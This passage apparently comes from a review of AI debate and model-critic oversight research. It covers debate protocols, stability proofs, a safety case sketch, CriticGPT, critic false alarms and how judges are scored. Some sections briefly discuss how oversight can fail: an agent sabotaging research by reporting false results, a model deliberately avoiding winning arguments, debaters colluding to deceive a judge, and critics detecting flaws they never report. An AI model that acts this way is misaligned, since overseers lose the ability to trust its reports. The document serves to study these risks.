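Suppose the critic first gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 60%. A proposer who had said "too high" gains 0.3 units, and one who had said "too low" loses 0.3. The units get larger with each round, so that a gain late in the debate makes up for any earlier losses. The proposer also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when its answer is closer to the critic's first estimate.

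Here the proposer has to find an error in the critic's probabilities, whereas in earlier recursive debates the critic had to find the error in the proposer's argument. In the example with 100 sub-claims, the critic gives each one a 1% chance of being false. The proposer cannot tell which one is false either, so it will almost certainly pick a true one, for which the critic's probability was off by just one percentage point. If the proposer hides the flaw among another 100 sub-claims in the next round, the critic's error shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the proposer gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

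The earlier calculation of 37% simplifies the protocol by treating the sub-claims as independent. The critic in the example knows that exactly one sub-claim is false, so the sub-claims are dependent and the chance that all of them hold is zero. If the critic gave the conclusion a probability near zero and then treated the sub-claims as independent, the implied probability would jump to 37%, and a proposer who had said "too low" would collect the difference. The critic must therefore give a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. Three sub-claims have eight combinations, but 100 have about 10^30. So the theorem covers debates that split each claim into a small, fixed number of parts, and a real debate would have to reach 100 sub-claims in stages.

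Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest proposer is guaranteed a minimum average payoff against any critic if it can answer every sub-question and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that for any dishonest proposer there is a critic, needing only somewhat more computation, that lowers the proposer's average payoff below that minimum by an amount proportional to how often the proposer answers wrongly. A proposer that seeks the highest payoff should therefore answer almost all questions correctly.

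The second result shows that a suitable critic exists, but not how to build one. The proof constructs the critic by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find such a critic by other means. The paper tests no models, but for future experiments Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, because the right critic depends on the proposer it faces. They also suggest using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own answers as the critic's estimates.

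### Stability, and who pays for it

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims cannot greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *ρ* (rho), which is lower for more stable arguments. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*.

Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose two thirds of the studies do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of these favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of them were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so *ρ* is 4. For an argument in which all 100 sub-claims must hold, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of each sub-claim being false can be enough to make the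 conclusion certainly false.

Without stability, a dishonest critic could exploit this gap by giving a true conclusion a very low probability and then giving the sub-claims nearly correct probabilities, each wrong by only a percentage point. The proposer would have no large error to point to. The protocol needs stability only to protect right answers, because the critic can still defeat wrong ones without it. If a proposer can find only an unstable argument, it loses even when its answer is right. The protocol therefore accepts more false alarms to avoid missed errors.

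This may be reasonable when the evidence is uncertain anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. For a pull request, a proposer could make its case more stable by supplying many tests, so that if any one test turned out to be poor evidence, the others would still make it likely that the code works. Mathematical proofs are less suitable because one bad step can ruin them, so the paper suggests requiring proofs that a computer can check and using debate for the rest.

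An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version of July 2026 defines stability using the separate probability of each sub-claim instead.

### A safety case with an empty box

The assumption matters for plans to use debate in practice. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The main danger in this setting is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper.

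The sketch rests on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, the agent seldom gives wrong answers at that equilibrium, further training during use keeps the error rate low, and a few errors cannot cause a disaster in the setting where the agent is used. Because UK AISI based the second claim on prover-estimator debate, which its researchers had not yet published, the sketch has to show that typical research questions have stable arguments. UK AISI did not know how to support this and left the evidence box for it blank in the diagram.

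They did not think safety strictly required stability, since a question without a stable argument would go unanswered rather than receive a false answer. But a system that leaves most important questions unanswered would be of little use. The sketch also identifies a weakness that the 2019 team would have recognised. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a proposer might use a term in different senses in different sub-claims. If people judge only the final sub-claims, they may never see the inconsistency.

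Another gap is that a model might deliberately avoid some winning arguments so that training does not reinforce them. The safety case sketch offers no reliable way to rule this out. It concludes that it cannot yet support a strong case for a system's safety, but expresses hope that further research will change this.

### Choosing which sub-claim to check by its importance

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic's probabilities with a simpler task. The proposer breaks its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. It loses if these answers would not support the original claim. Otherwise, the critic calculates *ρ* for the argument, and the proposer loses if *ρ* is above an agreed limit. If it is not, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the proposer must defend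 it in the same way. When the debate reaches its last sub-claim, a human judges it, and the proposer wins only if its answer was right.

The critic never has to work out which sub-claims are false. It only has to understand how they support the conclusion. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and the proposer says that they do. If the proposer is wrong, some of the papers it lists as supporting the assumption must not support it. The more papers it lists, the more of them must be false examples:

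| Papers the proposer lists as supporting the claim | Fewest false examples if the claim is wrong | Chance that one random check finds a false example | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

A proposer who lists 66 papers can therefore defend its claim under a limit of 4, but one who lists only 50 cannot, even if all 50 support the claim.

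Li and colleagues prove that an honest proposer always wins if it can answer every sub-question and keep *ρ* within the limit at every step. If the proposer's answer is wrong, the critic wins a debate of *d* levels with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, whatever the proposer does. With *ρ* at 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so the debate has to be repeated about 190 times for a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, a complete search of the same three levels would involve almost a million claims at the lowest level.

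The new protocol works for the same problems as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. Its guarantees hold for each individual question, whereas the 2025 theorem limits a dishonest proposer's success only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, so the critic need not adapt to a particular proposer. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but that prediction is untested, since their paper, too, contains proofs but no experiments with AI systems. They mention several earlier experiments with language models, but describe those as only "inspired by" the theoretical protocols.

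The protocol still cannot judge the argument with 100 sub-claims. If the limit on *ρ* is 4, the proposer loses as soon as it presents the argument, whether one sub-claim is false or all of them are true. If the limit is 100, the proposer can present the argument without immediately losing, but the critic has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw in each debate, which is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can avoid this problem if the critic and judge can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time. Even with an honest critic, the two would together need at least 80 judgements to tell a sound 100-step argument from one with a single hidden flaw at least 90% of the time. The result assumes that checking one sub-claim reveals nothing about the others.

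Using more information about how the judgements are made might avoid the limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the critic and have a single proposer convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this method works if the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the judgements, which is a special case of stability, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic formula. The second condition would avoid the limit, but Li and colleagues doubt that such methods could apply to people, because somebody would essentially have to "read the code" behind human judgement.

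## Model critics working for human evaluators

The theorems about debate describe what an ideal critic could do. Researchers have mostly tested how well real models spot flaws by using a single critique, with a person as the judge and no reply from the proposer. OpenAI researchers published two early studies of this kind in 2022 and 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but some of the same weaknesses also appear in 2026 models.

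### Criticising summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) chose a task that people could check fairly easily, summarising one aspect of a short text. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". Asked about the story's setting, a model answers that it is a medieval kingdom. A good critique points out that the setting is a video game. The researchers trained a language model to imitate critiques written by people. They also trained it to write summaries and to judge whether a summary contains a flaw and whether a critique is helpful.

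They then asked paid evaluators to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the most promising at the top, and could adopt any of them. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from the same person trying to hide a flaw.

Evaluators helped by a model critic found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. For model-written summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and many concerned omissions, but some identified serious errors. Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they adopted.

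A longer list of criticisms could just mean that people had believed false ones. The researchers made the model produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so it was bound to invent some flaws. The deliberately misleading summaries provided a check, because their writers knew what they had hidden and could judge each criticism:

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
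| Evaluator found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Help from model critics made evaluators more thorough without making them noticeably more gullible, since the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed. But they made more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones, and they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

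### Better critics and harder targets

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which evaluators found no flaw rose from less than 15% for the weakest models to more than 30% for the strongest. This is partly because stronger models make fewer mistakes. However, when Saunders and colleagues looked only at summaries in which people had found a flaw, those by stronger models were still harder to criticise, so the flaws themselves were also harder for a critic to point out.

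As models grew larger, their ability to criticise summaries improved faster than their own summaries became harder to criticise, so larger models were better at criticising their own work. The results were less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect that the ability to criticise would always grow faster. They also did not know whether the trend would hold if models were trained with rewards both to produce answers and to criticise them, as later experimenters have done.

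### Generating, discriminating and criticising

A person who relies on a critic needs it to explain flaws as well as detect them. Saunders and colleagues therefore compare three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer contains a flaw), and criticising (stating the flaw in words that a person can check).

They put generating, discriminating and criticising on one scale by measuring how good an answer each ability leads to. For generating, they take the average quality of a single answer. For discriminating, the model writes two answers and they keep the one it considers less likely to be flawed. For criticising, the model critiques each of the two answers, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and they keep the answer with the less serious problem.

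If discriminating leads to better answers than generating, the model can recognise some of its own bad work. If criticising also leads to better answers than generating, people can use the model's critiques to choose between its answers. If discriminating leads to better answers than criticising, the model may be detecting errors that it does not, or cannot, explain. Suppose a summary contains a serious error and the model gives it an 80% chance of being flawed, but its critique only mentions a comma. The person rightly dismisses that criticism and accepts the summary, even though the model had detected that something was wrong.

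Discriminating led to better answers than criticising for summaries, and larger models did not narrow the gap. Discriminating also did better on a logic task in which the model assigns true or false to the variables in a formula and the critic has to name a clause that comes out false. Criticising did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. One advantage of criticising in this comparison is that a critic can suggest a flaw it is unsure about and let the person check it, whereas a discriminator gets no such help.

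The gap does not prove that a model is withholding a specific criticism. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without having found a flaw in the summary it is judging. This would help a person decide which summaries to inspect, but it would give them no claim to check. Barnes was in a similar position in the debate about the water pipes.

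### Finding bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written in response to real requests. In one example, a program should open files only inside the folder "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT points out that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way.

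To train the critic, the researchers needed people to rate its critiques, but people often cannot tell whether an obscure complaint about code is correct. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Raters who knew about a bug agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

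McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones. The natural bugs were typical of the mistakes models make, but they included only ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already noticed. The inserted bugs were not typical, but they were more severe on average and harder for people to see.

Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to a human reviewer's more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without special training caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They made fewer comments than the models, and some did not know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought better reviewers could surely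 be found, but these were the kind of people OpenAI was using to check its models.

Another experiment used CriticGPT to look for errors that people had missed in ChatGPT's training data. It reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person reread the answer with the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a substantially lower rating 6% of the time. The critic was useful for deciding what to recheck, although most of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the critic picking out worse answers and how much from its critiques persuading the second reader.

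### Invented bugs and the cost of being thorough

CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs and trivial faults much more often than human reviewers. Training reduced the problem compared with ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate "quite high". They also found that critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. A critique with more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim.

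They built a way to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each piece of code, the critic produces 28 candidate critiques. A second model, trained to predict human ratings, scores each one, and the system adds a bonus for every passage of code that the critique comments on:

total = predicted rating + (bonus × number of passages)

Suppose a short critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and comments on two passages, while a longer one has a rating of 1.4 and comments on four. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so the system picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.5, they are 3.0 and 3.4, so it picks the long one. With a larger bonus, the system catches more bugs but also makes more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a model, because they would have had to collect data and train separately for each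 one to find out.

Human contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who worked without CriticGPT wrote much less thorough critiques but made the fewest false claims.

Both of the main test sets contained only code with a known bug, so they provide little evidence of how often CriticGPT would report bugs in correct code. The programs were also short, whereas a real bug can be spread over many lines or several files.

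### False alarms in newer models

Some later studies did include correct work. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) asked models to check database queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, flagged 64 of 75 faulty queries but also 5 of 15 correct ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 7 of the correct queries, o1-preview flagged one, and o3-mini flagged none. With only 15 correct queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

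*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why models misjudge code. Some models rejected correct programs because the code used elements they could not see, such as parts of Java's standard library. Others marked programs down for qualities unrelated to correctness. In a few cases, the model was right to reject a program because the automated tests had missed a real error. When models accepted faulty code, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they had overlooked a bug, sometimes a missing check that the task description had explicitly asked for.

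Errors are also easier to find when something draws attention to them. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tested whether models could recognise their own mistakes while using software tools. The models did better when a mistake produced an error message than when they chose the wrong tool but gave it valid inputs, which often produced no warning. Weaker models also tended to treat correct steps as mistakes.

A critic's instructions can also encourage false alarms. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model told to name three flaws may list three points of style. A critic that cannot approve an answer has to find fault even when nothing is wrong.

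In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) had four models answer questions about common misconceptions, criticise one another's answers and then revise their own. Pecher wanted critics to lean towards objecting, so the prompt told them to point out errors and did not ask whether they agreed. He checked the criticisms by hand for ten questions over four rounds and found that about 43% failed to support the correct answer. Models gave a right answer after about 90% of the criticisms that did support it, but after only 53% of the others. Good criticism may not have caused the right answers, since an easy question would tend to produce both. The sample is also small, and because models revised the answers, the study did not test how well a person would have filtered the criticisms.

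False alarms are less harmful when they only waste a person's time. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels images, a critic picks out labels that look wrong, and people check as many of these as the budget allows. For a set of about 50,000 small images, choosing labels at random wasted 4,866 checks on labels that were already correct. That number fell to 2,805 when GPT-4o criticised its own labels, and to 2,692 with the best critic from a different model. More than half of the wasted checks remained, but the critic helped people correct more errors with the same amount of work.

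### Models that solve problems better than they check them

By 2026, the best models could solve school mathematics problems almost perfectly, but Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that they often could not check other people's solutions. The researchers call this difference the production-evaluation gap.

A model can usually catch a wrong answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. To prevent this, the researchers built 1,001 solutions in which the final answer was correct but the reasoning was not. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, argued in a circle, or deleted a fact from the question while leaving it in the solution. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. The researchers also gave easier versions of the tasks to 195 people in the United States:

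| Task | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Reject a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

On the last task, o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6%. People outscored most of the models, but their problems all came from the easiest source, while the models were also given harder problems, on which the models scored lower. It is safer to compare how scores changed between tasks. People scored about 6 percentage points lower at spotting flawed reasoning than at solving problems, while GPT-5 scored more than 40 points lower.

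Even a critic with the best score could raise many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra rejected 9.5% of sound solutions, the highest rate among the nine models. Suppose a critic detects flawed reasoning as well as Claude Fable 5 but has Astra's false-alarm rate, and it reviews 1,000 solutions that reach the right answer, 100 of them through flawed reasoning. It would object to about 83 of the flawed solutions and 86 of the sound ones, so about half of its objections would be unjustified.

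Some of the models' mistakes came from excusing flaws they had found. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the right distance between the stops, 25 miles, but never mentions the 15. DeepSeek-R1 found the omission, assumed the student had done the subtraction without writing it down, and accepted the solution. GPT-5.4 found that the steps of another solution were out of order but did not count this as a real flaw. A human teacher might agree, but the grading instructions required the models to mark such solutions down.

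Sun and colleagues argue that a right answer biases the models towards approving the reasoning that leads to it. They tested this on four models whose internal workings they could inspect. While a model was grading a flawed solution that reached the right answer, they replaced the model's internal representation of that answer with that of a wrong one. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the mistaken approvals, depending on the model. The reasoning in the solution had not changed, so the answer clearly influenced the verdict. But a model may have rejected the solution only because the answer now looked wrong, so the reversals do not show that it had found the flaw in the reasoning.

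The researchers also looked for signs that the models had detected flaws without reporting them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell sound reasoning from flawed. In one model, GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had wrongly accepted. A probe trained on both kinds was still close to chance on the wrongly accepted ones. Asking the model for a fuller explanation might not help in these cases, because the probe found no sign that the model had recognised the flaw, though a more complex method might find signs the probe missed.

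Training models specifically to check each step has not solved the problem either. Sun and colleagues tested three such models on flawed reasoning that reached the right answer, and the models rejected it between 42% and 68% of the time. This may be because developers often label a step in the training data as good if another model continues from it and reaches the right answer. A strong model can correct a mistake along the way, so a bad step may get a good label.

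Models can also make such repairs silently. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes researchers had inserted into their reasoning and reached the right answer without mentioning an error. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this silent correction, and strengthening or weakening it changed how well the models detected errors. The models responded to the errors, but a person reading their reasoning would not learn that there had been any. This is a more direct case of the gap that Saunders and colleagues suspected in 2022.

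## How tests separate a useful critic from a persuasive one

A critic may win debates by finding errors or only by persuading the judge, and its win rate could be the same either way. Researchers usually distinguish the two by choosing questions with known answers, hiding the answers from the judge, and comparing its accuracy with and without a debate. The outcome depends heavily on the rules, because many of them give one side an advantage unrelated to being right.

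### When only the debaters can see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) described an experiment that several later teams built on. They used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, could read the story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. A program checked their quotations against the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified ones.

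In the consultancies, the judge could question the consultant. The researchers ran each question twice, once for each answer, and gave the consultant 300 words per turn so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate. The judges chose the right answer this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate clearly helped, but the judge had a lot of room to improve because the story was hidden from it. The model judge was close to guessing on its own but scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so any accurate quotation gave it new information. The quotation checker also helped the honest debater, because a liar could quote misleading passages but the judge would notice invented ones.

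Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find debates easier to read with them and real debates would include them.

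The researchers also measured persuasiveness separately from usefulness. They gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one player beats another. To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each argument and had a model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. When both debaters were more persuasive, the one defending the right answer had a bigger advantage, and judges became more accurate. When the researchers did the same for consultants, who argue without an opponent, it helped those defending wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate.

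### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains depended on hidden evidence. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

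When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article helped more. The results were much less encouraging on text questions where nothing was hidden. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately with a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, perhaps because it was too weak to follow one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

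Debaters can give the judge new information when the article is hidden from it, but when the judge can see the whole problem, they can only improve its reasoning, and it can often do much of that reasoning alone. The clearer gains from debate with hidden evidence are therefore weak support for using debate on problems that are too hard for the judge. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely train them to judge debates.

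Every debater rated still had an advantage when defending the right answer. But when nothing was hidden, that advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's persuasiveness, whereas it did in Khan and colleagues' study.

### Lies on request and honest mistakes

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so models argued for wrong answers because they were instructed to. Models trained to be honest can do this badly. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer, so they chose tempting wrong answers and rewrote the instructions to reduce the problem. If the models in a test argue half-heartedly for wrong answers, the truth may look easier to defend than it would be against a model trying hard to deceive.

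When a model chooses its own side, most of its wrong answers are honest mistakes. Kenton and colleagues studied this by selecting the cases in which a model's assigned side matched the answer it gave when asked directly. The model was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images. In consultancies, judges were about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, where an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected the model's wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of its right ones.

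Judges also rejected a consultant's wrong answer less often when the consultant had chosen it than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. A model may also argue better for something it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on 145 questions without an answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. They recorded the views of four models and kept only questions on which each model's answer stayed the same after rewording. In debates judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku, all four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed earlier.

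Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the advantage favours the true answer only when the model's belief is true. A model that believes something false would presumably have the same advantage when arguing for it, so a critic may find an honest mistake harder to refute than a deliberate lie.

Being persuasive in a debate also differed from writing arguments that a judge rates highly. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. A test that scores argument quality might therefore favour a different side from one that counts wins.

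### Who speaks last and whose answer comes first

Carro and colleagues also compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones, in which the second speaker has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. In every pairing but one, the second speaker won significantly more than the roughly 145 debates expected if order made no difference.

Some of this advantage may have come from the choice of sides. The opening model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its earlier view, and it often switched sides to suit that judge. The actual judge was told to be objective and did not play the character. If it tended to share the models' original views, the second speaker often had the easier side to defend. The judge seems to have had strong views, since it sided with the same answer in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given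 question. Having each model open once would not fix this, because both might switch to the same side.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates, but averaging over speaking order could hide a large advantage for whoever speaks last. Suppose the honest debater wins 75% of simultaneous debates. In sequential debates, it wins 85% when it speaks last and 65% when it speaks first. If the researchers choose the order at random, the average is still 75%, even though the order changes the honest debater's chances by 20 percentage points. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the difference, as it did in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits.

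Even in a simultaneous debate, one answer has to come first on the page. Khan and colleagues therefore had the model judge read each debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while staying more than 98% confident. The researchers can't swap the answers in a sequential debate because the second speaker's replies would no longer make sense, so they have to run the debate again.

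Judging each debate again with the answers swapped also doubles the number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues found that this did not significantly change average accuracy, so it was enough to put the right answer first or second at random. They report that when Khan and colleagues judged debates in only one order, the right answer always came first. A judge that tends to choose the first answer would then look more accurate than it is. Random placement corrects average accuracy for this bias, but an individual verdict may still depend on the position of the answer, which matters if each verdict becomes a training reward.

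### Why an accurate judge may give poor rewards

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol in which a model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight. In a milder case from the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, judges answering questions about an article they could not see were more accurate when a consultant chose its own side than when a debater did, even though they were poor at noticing the consultant's mistakes.

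The alternative is to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability it gives the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. These come from two separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the measure gives these results for three imaginary judges in a consultancy:

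| How the judge responds | *p*ₜ | *p*ᶠ | Accuracy if the consultant is honest half the time | Accuracy if it is honest 90% of the time | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Finds the truth slightly more convincing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.29 |
| Usually doubts a false answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |

The judge who believes everything looks much better when the consultant is usually honest, but its ASD stays at zero. The same row shows that the assigned form of consultancy is easy to beat because a trusting judge can be right only half the time. Debate can beat it just by letting the judge hear both sides.

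Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the judge is. A judge that always gives the true answer a probability of 55% is 100% accurate, and so is one that always gives it 95%. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored, so *p*ᶠ is 1 − *p*ₜ. The first judge therefore has an ASD of log 0.55 − log 0.45, or 0.20, and the second has one of log 0.95 − log 0.05, or 2.94.

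A model that always chose the option with the higher reward would be honest with either judge. Training may not produce such a perfect maximiser, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also consider a model that responds to rewards less reliably:

chance of arguing for the truth = *e*^(ASD/*β*) / (1 + *e*^(ASD/*β*))

A higher *β* means the model responds less to the difference in reward. With *β* at 1, the model would argue for the truth 55% of the time before the hesitant judge and 95% of the time before the confident one.

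The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the models arguing before it had a calculator, which the judge did not. To avoid infinite scores when a probability is zero, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors. Their formula then simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*ᶠ), so the highest possible score is 2:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
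| One argument for one answer, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate's lead over the judge working alone is modest, roughly the difference between giving the true answer a probability of 85% and 81%. Neither the number of turns nor their order made a significant difference, though the problems may have been too simple for long debates to help. Consultancy did so badly that the researchers think asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants also had different instructions from the models that gave a single argument.

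The ASD depends on models that can argue honestly or dishonestly when told to, so a model that is reluctant to argue dishonestly can distort it, as it can distort accuracy. The ASD is also an average, so it can hide a single piece of dangerous code that gets past the judge, which could be disastrous. Later experiments with a proposer and a critic use a different measure, macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. None of these measures shows whether a judge would keep rewarding honesty after models had trained against that judge.

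### Rating the judge and the debaters separately

If better models make a debate more accurate, the improvement could come from the judge or from the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, separate these by giving each model one Elo rating as a judge, *E*ⱼ, and another as a debater, *E*ᴅ. The judge wins if it identifies the right answer, and its chance of winning is:

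1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴅ − *E*ⱼ)/400))

The judge wins half the time if the ratings are equal and about 76% of the time if its rating is 200 points higher.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters hardly changed. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much with ability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

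The flat debater ratings are harder to interpret. The method treats the two debaters as a single opponent of the judge, although one of them is defending the right answer. If a more capable model is better at both exposing errors and hiding them, the two improvements could cancel out. Khan and colleagues rated debaters separately for right and wrong answers, which is more informative about whether a critic is useful. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, and they warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

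### Testing without an answer key

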